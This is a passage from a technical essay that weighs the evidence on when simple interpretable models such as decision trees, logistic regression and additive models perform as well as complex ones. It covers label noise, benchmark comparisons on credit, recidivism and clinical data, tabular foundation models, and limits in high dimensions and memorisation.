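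Boner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, used the same shrinkage to work out how much simpler the best model becomes. Many methods for finding small models minimise

error + λ × size,

where size might be the number of leaves and λ is the penalty for each one. Noise reduces what an extra leaf gains in accuracy but not what it costs in size. On average over the possible flips, the best model for the noisy data with penalty λ is therefore the best model for the clean data with penalty λ/(1 − 2ρ). In other words, noise acts as *regularisation*, the general name for penalising complexity during training.

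For COMPAS, a well-known data set on reoffending, cross-validation gave a penalty of 0.77 points per leaf. Without added noise, an extra leaf has to lower the error by more than 0.77 points to be worth including. With 30% of the outcomes flipped, it has to lower the error on the original outcomes by more than 1.9 points. The best tree under noise is therefore the same size or smaller.

Boner and colleagues extended this to the rest of the Rashomon set. If noise pushes the best clean-data model more than 2ρθ behind the new best model in penalised score, every model that enters the set because of the noise is simpler than that clean-data model. They also showed that strong inputs lose more of their signal to noise than weak ones do, so more inputs come close to the best.

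In Boner and colleagues' experiments on four recidivism and four credit data sets, the optimal trees had fewer leaves as the flip rate rose to 30%, roughly as the formula predicts. Accuracy on unflipped test data changed very little. To approximate an average over possible flips, they joined 250 noisy copies of each data set before fitting a tree. A lender has only one copy, and if it is small, the best tree for it may differ from the one the theory describes.

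### Noisy and noiseless problems

Rudin draws on this work in her 2025 reply to Breiman to argue that the huge neural networks that dominate computer vision and language "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems because they can't. She counts vision and language as non-noisy, meaning that the inputs settle the outcome, as a photograph settles whether it shows a chair.

One of her examples is a project that began in 2007 to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York City. The data included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and records of underground equipment going back to the 1880s. Boosting and support vector machines did no better than logistic regression. Power engineers could also comment on the simpler model and help the team find problems in the data.

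The distinction is less clear for images than the chair example suggests. As evidence that label noise is common, Semenova and colleagues cite reports that 8.0% to 38.5% of labels in real data sets are noisy. At least three of the five works they cite for this concern pictures that people or automatic methods mislabeled, yet complex networks still clearly outperform simple models on image data. The picture still determines the correct label, so this doesn't directly contradict the noise explanation, but it shows that noise in the training labels needn't make simple models competitive.

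### Next-word prediction

The task on which developers train language models is a harder case for Rudin's division. The model is given some text and has to predict the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. This is a noisy problem by her definition, because the preceding text does not determine what comes next. For example, the words "the winning lottery number was" do not determine the number that follows. The same is true to a lesser degree of most sentences, since a writer could usually have continued in several ways.

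Yet large networks do best at this task. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes modern AI as mostly making use of what comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. A standard measure of such a predictor is its *log-perplexity*, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower is better, and a predictor that was always certain and right would score zero.

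OpenAI reported a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a more recent model, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If these figures use natural logarithms, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the right token rose from 37% to 47%. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows that the loss of Anthropic's models has also fallen over time. The tokens are still far from certain, but better models keep finding more pattern in them.

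Nobody knows how much of the remaining loss is noise. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists an "unknown floor" among the difficulties that Pachocki himself named. But the floor is very unlikely to be zero, because text contains telephone numbers, names and free choices that the earlier words don't determine.

Language models acquire much of their ability by learning from a noisy problem, even if people use them mainly for tasks with definite answers, such as translating a contract or fixing a program. Rudin may have had those uses in mind. A later section gives the measured gaps between simple and large models on the noisy problem.

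### Sample size and structure

The bound helps explain why noise doesn't favour simple models here. The number of records and the logarithm of the number of good models affect it only through their ratio. With a thousand times as many records, the logarithm can be a thousand times as large without changing the bound, which allows models with descriptions roughly a thousand times as long. The pressure towards simplicity therefore weakens as the dataset grows.

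Noise affects the bound much less than sample size. The variance of a yes-or-no loss cannot exceed 0.25, so for the model with 5% error, noise can multiply the square-root term by at most 2.3. Going from 1,000 records to a million divides that term by 32. About 2,600 records with a flip rate of 0.2 give the same bound as 1,000 clean records.

Structure, meaning how much a complex model could gain with unlimited data, also matters. Suppose the best complex model is three points more accurate than the best simple one on clean outcomes. At a flip rate of 0.2, this advantage falls to 1.8 points. On 1,000 records, the training error can be off by up to 9.75 points, so overfitting could easily outweigh the advantage. On a million records, it can be off by at most 0.27 points, so an analyst should be able to find the better model and confirm that it is better.

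Some noisy problems have no good simple model. In the previous section's example, the right answer is "yes" whenever an odd number of ten inputs are "yes". If noise flips a fifth of the answers, the correct rule is right 80% of the time, while a decision tree that tests at most nine inputs is right only half the time. The noise narrows the gap from 50 percentage points to 30, but the small tree is still no better than guessing.

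Sample size and structure together seem to explain the pattern better than noise alone. Next-word prediction is noisy, but complex models do better at it because the structure is intricate and the corpus is enormous. The 2023 experiments used data sets of 90 to 10,459 records, so they can't show whether simple models would remain competitive with a million. Adding noise at a fixed sample size favoured smaller trees in those experiments, but the results don't establish how much of the success of simple models on real data comes from noise and how much from having few records.

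Rudin's defenders can reasonably reply that she never claimed noise is sufficient. Her argument also requires that the simple class can represent functions from the complex class well enough, which is the closeness condition in the existence theorems. Next-word prediction probably fails this condition, so it doesn't refute the argument as she states it. But if the outcome depends on closeness, a regulator who knows only that a problem is noisy can't tell whether a simple model will perform well enough.

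Defenders can also point out that many high-stakes data sets will stay small. A hospital cannot collect a million patients with a rare disease, and a court's records from 30 years ago may be a poor guide to people released today. It hardly matters in such cases that the push towards simplicity would fade with unlimited data. This reply is weaker for a national lender or a large insurer, which may have millions of records.

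I think the best reply is that one effect of noise doesn't fade, at least going by the mathematics in these two papers.

A real difference of three points shrinks to 1.8 points at a flip rate of 0.2, however many records the lender has, so someone who can accept a loss of two points could use the simpler model. Similarly, if a regulator fixes the penalty on model size to keep models readable, the regularising effect that Boner and colleagues found remains at any sample size. But in the example, noise reduces the loss from restricting the model by 40% and does not eliminate it.

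### Causes beyond noise

Work from 2026 adds several other reasons why many models do equally well. One is redundant inputs. Parikh gives the example of two inputs with a correlation of 0.99, and age in years and age in days are a similar pair. A model can shift weight from one to the other with little effect on its predictions, even when the labels contain no noise. Redundancy also favours simple models, because a model can drop nine of ten inputs that carry much the same information.

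Parikh adds that the multiplicity caused by noise and limited data vanishes as the data grow, but models whose true errors are within the tolerance stay near-optimal.

Besides random starting points, *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) names the order of the training data as a source of distinct but equally good neural networks. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) cites evidence that how analysts prepare the data strongly affects both the size of the Rashomon set and how much its members differ, but none of these factors makes the models simple.

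*Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) explains more directly why simple models can do well. Researchers rarely record everything that determines an outcome. Suppose the outcome depends on a hidden state, such as a patient's true health, and the researcher sees only a measurement that has correlation r with it. If the state and the measurement are jointly normal, the degree-k part of the pattern is multiplied by rᵏ. At r = 0.5, the linear part keeps half its size, the quadratic part a quarter and the cubic part an eighth.

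Missing information can therefore make outcomes look random and also smooth away the complicated part of the pattern. This could explain why noise and good simple models so often occur together in data about people, even if the noise isn't what makes the simple models good. More records of the same kind would not recover the lost detail. However, Lin and colleagues stress that the pattern does not become linear. A purely quadratic relationship becomes a weaker quadratic one, which a straight line still misses.

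A flexible model can also lose its advantage when conditions change. Suppose it learns a curve in one hospital, and in a second hospital the curve has the same shape but only 40% of the strength. The flexible model overshoots by 60% of the original curve, while a linear model that ignores the curve is off by only 40%, so the linear model has the lower squared error. The flexible model does better if the curve keeps more than 50% of its strength. If the straight-line part of the relationship changes instead, the linear model's predictions suffer too. A random test split from the first hospital would show the flexible model ahead in all of these cases, so it can overstate how much performance would be lost in the second hospital by allowing only simple models.

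## How often simple models match the best on tabular data

The existence theorems and the noise experiments give reasons to expect good simple models, at least on tabular data. Rudin and colleagues stated this expectation strongly in 2021, writing that on such data "most machine learning algorithms tend to perform similarly". Several groups have since compared simple and complex models on enough data sets to check how often this holds and how large the differences are.

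### Thirty-eight data sets and a five-point tolerance

In 2024 Rudin and colleagues wrote that results like those on the FICO loan data hold for "an astounding number of other datasets". They cited Semenova and colleagues' study of 38 classification data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection at the University of California, Irvine. Most of the data sets have between 15 and 25 inputs. Semenova and colleagues ran five algorithms on each and counted two of them, CART and logistic regression, as simple. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability.

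The five algorithms came within about five points of each other wherever the Rashomon ratio was large. Where the ratio was small, they sometimes tied and sometimes differed widely, so the finding doesn't give the share of data sets on which simple models match the best ones.

Semenova and colleagues also fitted trees of every depth from one to seven. On most of the data sets, training error fell over the first few levels and then changed little. On some, including the credit card data, a tree of depth one did about as well as the deepest trees. This is better evidence for simple models than the ratios are, although a tree of depth seven may be much less accurate than the best available model.

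Five points is also a large gap to tolerate in decisions about people. If a court system makes 10,000 bail decisions a year and the better model is wrong 10% of the time, using a model that is five points worse would increase the number of mistakes from 1,000 to 1,500 a year.

### Reoffending

COMPAS is the name of both the reoffending data used earlier and a commercial risk score that some American courts use. The company that sells the score keeps its formula secret. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, compared the score with much simpler models on records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida.

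| Prediction method | Share of correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Predict no new arrest for anybody | 55% |
| COMPAS | 65.4% |
| Support vector machine with seven inputs | 65.2% |
| Logistic regression with age and number of previous convictions | 66.8% |

Rudin reported in 2018 that the three-rule model from the first section, which uses only age, sex and prior offences, has true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS on the county's data. Restricting the choice to simple models seems to sacrifice little or no performance on this problem.

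COMPAS is right about ten percentage points more often than simply predicting no new arrest for everyone. With a five-point tolerance, a model could lose half of that advantage and still count as near-optimal.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on the UCI data. If predictive power means the improvement over a blanket guess, a 10% gap would be one percentage point on the Florida data. If guessing were wrong half the time and the best model only 3% of the time, the same gap would be 4.7 points, and the simple model would make more than twice as many mistakes as the best one.

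### Credit

The FICO data describe borrowers' credit histories with 23 inputs, and the task is to predict who will default. About half of the borrowers defaulted, and the two groups seem especially hard to tell apart. FICO released the data for a competition in explaining black-box models. According to Rudin and colleagues, the organisers believed that no model could be both interpretable and accurate on these data, so nobody can have picked this example for being easy for simple models.

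The most accurate black box in the comparison, a support vector machine, was right 72.7% of the time. Boosted trees reached 72.3% and an eight-layer neural network 72.2%. The seven-leaf tree roughly matched all three, at about 72%. A sparse additive model that uses 11 of the inputs also reached 72.3% and took about three seconds to fit.

The most accurate model was a larger additive model, at 73.8%, which Rudin and colleagues count as interpretable, so requiring interpretable models would not have reduced accuracy here. A rule that required a seven-leaf tree would have reduced it by about 1.8 percentage points, which means about 180 more wrong predictions among 10,000 borrowers, although differences of this size are within the variation between test samples.

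### Clinical prediction

Accuracy is a poor measure when the outcome is rare. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that labels every patient healthy is right 98% of the time. So medical researchers usually report the *AUC*, which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In this section, one point means a difference of 0.01 in AUC.

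Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 clinical studies in *A Systematic Review Shows No Performance Benefit of Machine Learning over Logistic Regression for Clinical Prediction Models*. The studies contained 282 comparisons between logistic regression and more flexible methods such as random forests and neural networks. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference in AUC was zero. In the other 137, the flexible methods were ahead by enough to raise an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81. Much of the apparent advantage of flexible methods in medicine may therefore come from flawed comparisons, such as those where researchers tune the flexible method more carefully than logistic regression.

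The review is strong evidence that logistic regression is hard to beat on typical clinical data, but it supports a narrower claim than its title. The average gap of zero has a margin of error of about three points at an AUC of 0.75. The average also doesn't show how often the gap is small, since large gains in some studies could cancel losses in others. Half of the studies had 1,250 patients or fewer, and overfitting hurts flexible methods most in small samples. A logistic regression with 19 inputs, the median number the studies considered, also has more inputs than the scorecards doctors use at the bedside.

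### The choice of simple class

There are several kinds of simple model, and on some data sets the choice among them matters more than the choice between simple and complex. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) proposed a new type of neural network and compared it with familiar models on seven data sets, using macro F1. The F1 score for a class combines the share of its members that the model finds with the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct. Macro F1 is the average over the classes, with rare classes counting as much as common ones. In the table, the best black box is whichever of a random forest, boosted trees (XGBoost) and a plain neural network scored highest.

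| Data set | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Best black box | Gap to the better simple model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 | 1.5 points |
| Bank customers leaving | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.751 | 1.6 |
| Income in the US census | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 | 2.8 |
| Spam | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.957 | 3.6 |
| Car ratings | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 | 4.2 |
| Forest cover | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 | 9.8 |
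| Hand gestures | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 | 19.0 |

Neither logistic regression nor trees are a safe choice for every problem. On the car ratings, a regulator who allowed only logistic regression would lower performance by 62 points, and one who allowed trees would lower it by four. On the German credit data, logistic regression does better than the tree, trailing XGBoost by only 1.5 points compared with the tree's seven.

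Some of these gaps are weak evidence about the model class. All the inputs in the car data are categories, such as a low, medium or high price. A linear model does much better on such data when each category has its own weight than when the categories are numbered in order, so the score of 0.358 may partly reflect how the inputs were coded. The forest data have 581,012 records, and a tree that scores 0.844 on them probably has far too many leaves to read. The gesture inputs come from motion sensors, so the task is more like recognising a signal than judging a loan application.

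Elhadri and colleagues describe their own model as fully interpretable, but it isn't simple in the sense used here, because a person can't read it in full. It adds up learned features, and a separate program looks for a short rule that describes when each one is active. The program can't always find a rule for every feature, and the rules it finds cover only some of the cases in which a feature is active. A single prediction on the forest data also involves about 115 active features. If the model did count as simple, the number of data sets with a gap under two points would rise from two to five.

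Additive models do better than logistic regression or single trees. The most common kind in recent comparisons is the *explainable boosting machine*, or EBM, which uses boosted trees to learn one curve for each input and adds up the curves. Zhao and Welsch (2026), in *FlagGAM*, tested it against XGBoost on six medical, credit, income and marketing data sets, and averaged the AUC over 1,000 random splits of each. The EBM's AUC was lower than XGBoost's by 0.1 points on breast cancer, 0.7 on income, 1.1 on diabetes, 1.3 on heart disease, 1.4 on bank marketing and 2.3 on German credit. Logistic regression's AUC was lower than XGBoost's by 0.7 to 5.7 points.

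A model that adds up separate curves still fails when the effect of one input depends on another. City bicycle rentals, for example, peak at commuting times on working days and in the afternoon at weekends, so no single curve for the hour of the day fits both. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) measured the typical error in rentals per hour. It was 141.9 for a linear model, 99.8 for an EBM with one curve per input, and 49.4 for an EBM that could also use pairs of inputs. Allowing pairs halved the error on the bicycle data, but it raised the AUC by less than one point on Koike's three classification data sets.

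Koike also questions whether people can read the better model. The combined effect of two inputs has to be shown as a contour map instead of a curve, and Koike argues that the maps an EBM learns are often too irregular for anyone to check against what they know. His own model allows only smooth hills and valleys, 15 of them in this test, and had an error of 66.0. Going by these figures, restricting the model to maps that people can check raises the error by about 17 rentals an hour.

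The difference between yes-or-no questions and numerical predictions also shows up in the largest comparison of interpretable models. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran 16 methods on 216 data sets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. On the 137 with a numerical outcome, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, were clearly ahead, and linear models did worst. On the 79 with a yes-or-no outcome, the scores of all but one weak method overlapped heavily, and there was no stable ranking. Billa and colleagues also could not use a data set's size, balance or other measurable features to predict which method would do best on it.

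This is probably because a yes-or-no prediction only has to fall on the right side of a threshold, which a crude model is often accurate enough to do, while every error in a predicted number counts against the model. Billa and colleagues included no black boxes, so their results show how much it matters which class of simple model is chosen, but not how far the best simple model is from the best model overall.

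### Finding the best simple model

Part of the gap in these comparisons arises because CART searches greedily, so it can miss a good tree when questions are useful only in combination. Suppose there are 20 inputs, 18 of them irrelevant, and the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of the other two is "yes". A tree with four leaves gets every case right. But neither useful input predicts anything alone, so CART may start with an irrelevant input that looks useful by chance.

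Checking every tree would avoid this, but there are far too many. Exact solvers such as GOSDT, which found the seven-leaf tree for the FICO data, save work by ruling out large groups of trees at once. Suppose a tree's score is its error plus one point for each leaf, and the best tree so far has an error of 26% and four leaves, for a score of 30. The solver then considers a leaf that would hold 60% of the records and get 29% of all records wrong. Any tree with that leaf has an error of at least 29% and at least two leaves, so its score is at least 31, and the solver can discard all such trees. Once the solver has checked or discarded every tree, the best one it found is provably optimal.

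GOSDT proves that a tree is optimal only for the yes-or-no inputs it is given. Somebody first has to turn age or income into questions such as "under 30?", and other cut-off points might allow a better tree.

TreeFARMS, which lists every near-optimal sparse tree, uses a similar search. Rudin and colleagues describe comparable methods for additive models and scorecards, and say that all of them finish within minutes on most problems of reasonable size. A hospital or lender can then choose among many good models. A lender, for example, could look for one in which a worse payment history never leads to a more favorable prediction.

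Better search improves accuracy modestly, and the usual estimate is one to two points over CART at the same depth limit. Billa and colleagues found that the scores of GOSDT and of greedy trees up to six questions deep overlapped heavily on the 79 yes-or-no data sets, and that methods which optimise for sparsity take much longer to train. One or two points can decide whether a tree meets a two-point tolerance, but better search is very unlikely to close the 10- and 19-point gaps on the forest and gesture data.

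The hard part of searching for a good additive model is choosing which inputs to combine. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) fitted a large neural network, a black box, to the data. They worked out which combinations of inputs its predictions depended on and gave the four most frequent ones to an EBM. They then ranked six models on small data sets with numerical outcomes, each with fewer than 2,000 records and fewer than ten inputs. The neural network had the best average rank, at 1.6, followed by the EBM at 2.3, XGBoost at 3.3, linear regression at 4.3 and single trees at 4.8, though ranks don't show how large the differences were. A black box can therefore make it easier to find a simple model, even where a rule forbids deploying the black box itself.

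### Tabular foundation models

For years boosted trees were the leading models on tabular data, and ordinary neural networks often did worse. TabPFN, the neural network that Jia and colleagues used, is a newer kind of competitor called a *tabular foundation model*. Its developers train it once on a very large number of tables, many of them artificial. A lender can then give it past loans together with new applications, and it predicts the outcomes of the new loans without further training.

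The main public ranking is TabArena, a benchmark of 51 data sets. *TabArena* (2025) reported that in June 2025, two carefully tuned neural networks and the boosted-tree program LightGBM led the overall table. The second version of TabPFN ranked eleventh, although it came first on more data sets than any other method. *TabAbax* (2026) gives the full table for October 2026, in which foundation models hold the top ten places among 99 entries.

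TabArena reports a measure called *improvability*, which *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines as the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than a given method's, averaged over data sets. If a model has an error of 20 on a data set and the best method has 16, the model's improvability there is 20%. LimiX-2 is the foundation model with the lowest overall improvability.

| Method | 38 classification data sets | 13 data sets with numerical outcomes |
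|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 | 4.1% | 1.0% |
| LightGBM | 19.3% | 10.6% |
| EBM | 22.1% | 16.4% |
| Linear models | 32.1% | 38.7% |

These are relative errors, not percentage points of accuracy. As a rough guide, if the averages described a single typical data set, LightGBM's classification error would be about 3% lower than the EBM's, and LimiX-2's would be about 19% lower. For yes-or-no outcomes, the benchmark measures error as the distance from a perfect AUC of 1.

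| AUC of the EBM | Points behind LightGBM | Points behind LimiX-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 4.7 |
| 0.85 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Strong foundation models have widened the gap between simple models and the best ones. A readable additive model typically loses less than a point to boosted trees, but several times as much to the best foundation model. Judging by TabArena's Elo ratings for classification, which work like chess ratings, an EBM should beat LightGBM on about one data set in three but should beat LimiX-2 on only about one in 40.

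The change is recent. Tuned LightGBM's overall improvability rose from 8.3% in June 2025 to 17.1% in October 2026. If its own errors stayed the same, the lowest error on a typical data set fell by about a tenth over those 16 months. Part of that fall may be luck, because the best score on each data set is more likely to be a lucky one when the table has more entries.

The EBM figures in the table come from tuning the model and averaging several versions of it. An EBM with default settings, which is closer to a model a person would print out and read, has an improvability of 23.6% on classification. TabArena has no entries for single trees or scorecards, so it doesn't measure how far the smallest models trail the best ones.

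The gap may be smaller on noisy data about people. TabAbax's developers train this foundation model on artificial tables, after removing those whose outcomes are hard to predict. They warn that this filtering may weaken the model on data with a weak signal and a lot of noise, which they say includes many real data sets. Data on reoffending and loan default are of this kind. The developers' warning doesn't measure the gap, but a lender can do so by running a foundation model and an EBM on its own records.

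### How the choice of data sets affects the count

A claim like "simple models keep up on 80% of data sets" depends on who chose the data sets. Researchers who propose a new interpretable method have an incentive to test it on data sets where it does well. Billa and colleagues criticise small, hand-picked collections for this reason. They started from all 450 data sets in PMLB, a public repository, and removed more than half. Some of those removed were artificial and followed exact formulas from physics, which would have favoured methods that search for formulas. Others had too many missing values or more than two possible answers.

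The last exclusion probably matters most. The 38 UCI data sets all have two classes, since Semenova and colleagues converted those that didn't, and so do the six that Zhao and Welsch used. In the table from Elhadri and colleagues, the three data sets with more than two classes (cars, forests and gestures) have the three largest gaps. One can always split a problem with many classes into several yes-or-no questions, as Billa and colleagues argue, but a person would then have to read several models and understand how their outputs combine.

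Benchmarks designed to rank algorithms have the opposite bias. A data set on which every method gets the same score is useless for ranking, so the benchmark's builders have a reason to leave it out. A lender with that kind of data may therefore find nothing similar in the benchmark.

A few data sets also recur. Three of the comparisons above use the census income data and two use the German credit data, so four papers that agree about these data sets do not provide four independent pieces of evidence.

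*TabAbax* also reports results on BeyondArena, a newer benchmark of 142 data sets. On its classification tasks, the leading foundation model, Kumo-Tabular, has about 13% lower error than tuned LightGBM, compared with about 15% on TabArena. The lead of foundation models over boosted trees therefore doesn't seem to depend on one selection of data. BeyondArena has no EBM entry, so its results can't confirm the gap for additive models.

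How often simple models match the best also depends on whether the test data are clean. After training, Zhao and Welsch deleted input values, as happens when a clinic's records are incomplete, and added noise. On the three data sets where they tried this, their own additive model, which treats a missing value as no evidence either way, lost the least AUC on average.

### How often the gap is under one, two or five points

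We can't estimate from these data how often simple models match the best in general. Most large benchmarks report ranks or relative errors, and the clinical review reports an average. Only two of the comparisons above let us count the datasets in a whole collection on which a simple model comes within a given number of points of the best, and both are small.

| Comparison | Permitted models | Under 1 point | Under 2 points | Under 5 points |
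|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elhadri and colleagues, macro F1 | Logistic regression | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| | Decision tree | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| | Better of the two | 0 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Zhao and Welsch, AUC | Logistic regression | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| | EBM | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The gap between the best simple model and the complex models is under one point on 0% to 33% of the data sets, depending on the comparison, under two points on 29% to 83%, and under five points on 71% to 100%. The two comparisons cover 11 different data sets, two of which appear in both. They use different measures of performance, and their complex models are one generation older than the strongest foundation models.

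The EBM would fall within the strict tolerances on fewer data sets if it were compared with those newer models. If LimiX-2's average advantage on TabArena held for each of Zhao and Welsch's six data sets, the EBM would be within one point of LimiX-2 on one data set, two points on three, and five points on all six. The gaps on bank marketing and German credit would be almost four points.

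## Why simple models can be missing in high dimensions

Most of the tables in the previous section had no more than a few dozen columns. Even a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and a chatbot may have to answer questions about millions of people and places. The existence theorems require closeness, meaning that every good complex model has a simple model near it. Approximation theory, information theory and the theory of computation each give a reason closeness could fail on such tasks, though there is a counterargument to each.

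### Cutting up the input space

A decision tree divides the possible inputs into boxes and gives one answer in each. Suppose a tree has to approximate a function of d inputs, each scaled from 0 to 1, and the function's value never changes by more than the input that changes most. In their 2019 preprint, Semenova and colleagues list a result that covers such functions. With N constant pieces on a fixed grid, the error is at most a constant times N^(−1/d).

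If that constant is 1, reaching an error of 0.1 takes N = 10^d pieces, which amounts to dividing each input's range into ten intervals and giving every combination of intervals its own answer.

| Inputs | Pieces for an error of 0.1 | Questions on the tree's longest path, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 34 |
| 3,072 (a 32 by 32 colour image) | 10^3,072 | 10,205 |

The formula only gives an upper limit on the error, so a better type of model might need far fewer pieces. But every type of model has this problem if it has to handle every smooth function. Dividing the range of each input into five gives 5^d cells, and a smooth function can have either a peak or a dip of 0.1 at the centre of each cell. No model can stay within less than 0.1 of two such functions everywhere, so each one needs its own model, and it takes 5^d bits to specify which. That is 25 bits for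 two inputs, about 9.8 million for ten, and about 10^2,147 for the image.

This is a worst case, and closeness only has to hold for the good models on one data set. The FICO loan data have 23 inputs, so the formula would allow for 10²³ pieces, yet a tree with seven leaves came within about two points of the best model. We can't assume closeness when there are many inputs, but the approximation argument doesn't prove that it fails on any particular task.

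### Real data fill little of the space

Most combinations of pixel values look like static, so a rule for photographs need not cover them. The relevant measure is the *intrinsic dimension* of the data, the number of independent directions in which they vary around a typical example. A crumpled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of two, even though each point on it has three coordinates.

Researchers estimate this number from how quickly the count of neighbours around a data point grows with the radius searched. Doubling the radius takes in about four times as many neighbours on the sheet, and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) applied a method of this kind to whole image collections. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang,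 Chen and Chung, 2026) used several newer methods on single classes, such as pictures of koalas.

| Images | Numbers per image | Pope and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Pieces for an error of 0.1, from the 2021 estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 7–13 | 12–20 | 10⁷ to 10¹³ |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 13–26 | 16–34 | 10¹³ to 10²⁶ |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 150,528 | 26–43 | 21–59 | 10²⁶ to 10⁴³ |

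Pope and colleagues also trained neural networks to tell artificial pictures of two dog breeds apart. The networks needed more pictures when the intrinsic dimension was higher, but changing the number of pixels had little effect. This supports the reply, since the task's difficulty seems to depend on the intrinsic dimension.

Even the smaller number is too large for a readable tree. In the worst case, a tree with 100 leaves reaches an error of 0.1 only if the intrinsic dimension is two or less. The few directions in which photographs vary also don't correspond to single pixels that a tree could test. Pope and colleagues made each of their dog pictures from at most 128 numbers, but they used a large neural network to turn those numbers into an image.

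Estimates of intrinsic dimension are also uncertain. Huang and colleagues cite a study that used diffusion models, a type of image generator, to estimate that individual MNIST digits have 66 to 152 dimensions. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) found large differences between classes within the same dataset and suggests that no single limit on intrinsic dimension may hold for real data.

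### Functions built from small parts

Models can also do better than the grid by adapting to the function. If the outcome depends on only three of the 3,072 inputs, a tree that ignores the others needs about 1,000 boxes. It needs even fewer if the function is nearly flat over large regions, because one big box can cover each region.

Many functions that depend on every input are *compositional*, meaning they combine simpler functions of a few inputs each. For example, a function of eight inputs might combine them in pairs, then combine the four results in pairs, and then combine the last two. Each combination has only two inputs, so a 10 × 10 table can approximate it.

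According to *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of deep learning, a network with one hidden layer needs on the order of ε^(−d) parameters to reach an error of ε, even for these functions. A deep network that copies the function's structure needs only about d × ε^(−2). Ignoring constants, for an error of 0.1 the deep network needs 1,000 parameters instead of 10 billion for ten inputs, and 307,200 instead of 10^3,072 for the small image. More generally, the paper concludes that a deep network of manageable size can approximate every function that a computer can calculate efficiently.

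This explains how large networks can succeed on images, but a person can't read 307,200 parameters. The reply helps simple models only when the parts repeat, as in the earlier example of checking for an odd number of "yes" inputs. Small trees fail at this, but a one-line program can do it by starting from "no" and switching its answer each time it reads a "yes". So a short program can be near-optimal even when no small tree is.

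A function can be compositional and still be hard to approximate. *Compositional Sparsity, Approximation Classes, and Parametric Transport Equations* (2022) cites a theorem of Kolmogorov and Arnold, by which every continuous function of many inputs can be built from additions and continuous functions of one input. If composition alone made functions easy to approximate, every continuous function would be easy. Some are still hard because the one-input functions can be extremely jagged.

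It is also unclear why real tasks should have the right compositional structure. *Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse* (2016) offers only the conjecture that the human brain's wiring may be compositional, and that people may describe images and pose problems in ways that reflect it.

### A billion facts

Some tasks need a large model even if every part of the function is easy. Suppose a system has to recall the birth dates of a million people. If one person's date doesn't help predict another's, no short rule can produce them all, so the system has to store them.

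N independent facts that each have T equally likely values can form T^N possible sets, so a model that can represent any of these sets needs at least N × log₂T bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated made-up people with six independent attributes, such as birth date, university and employer. These amount to 47.6 bits per person, or about 8 bits per fact. A billion such facts take about 7.9 billion bits, or roughly one gigabyte. By comparison, 79 bits are enough to specify any of the 4.4 × 10²³ small trees described earlier, so such a tree can hold about ten facts.

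Allowing some errors reduces the minimum storage only slightly. If each fact has 256 possible values and the system may get 5% of the facts wrong, the minimum falls by about 9%.

Neural networks need more storage than the minimum. Allen-Zhu and Li trained language models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on the made-up biographies. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact during training, and about 1 bit after 100. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings of digits, which have no pattern to learn, and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for models that had to memorise random labels.

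| Measurement | Bits per parameter | Parameters for a billion facts |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, random strings | 3.6 | 2.2 billion |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 4.0 billion |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | 1 | 7.9 billion |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, random labels | 0.8 | about 10 billion |

These figures describe what training achieved, so they don't prove that a smaller network is impossible. A parameter stored in 8 bits can't hold more than 8 bits of information, so a network of such parameters would still need at least about a billion of them. Training on ordinary web text probably gives worse results than the table shows. When seven-eighths of the training text was useless, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge at 100 exposures.

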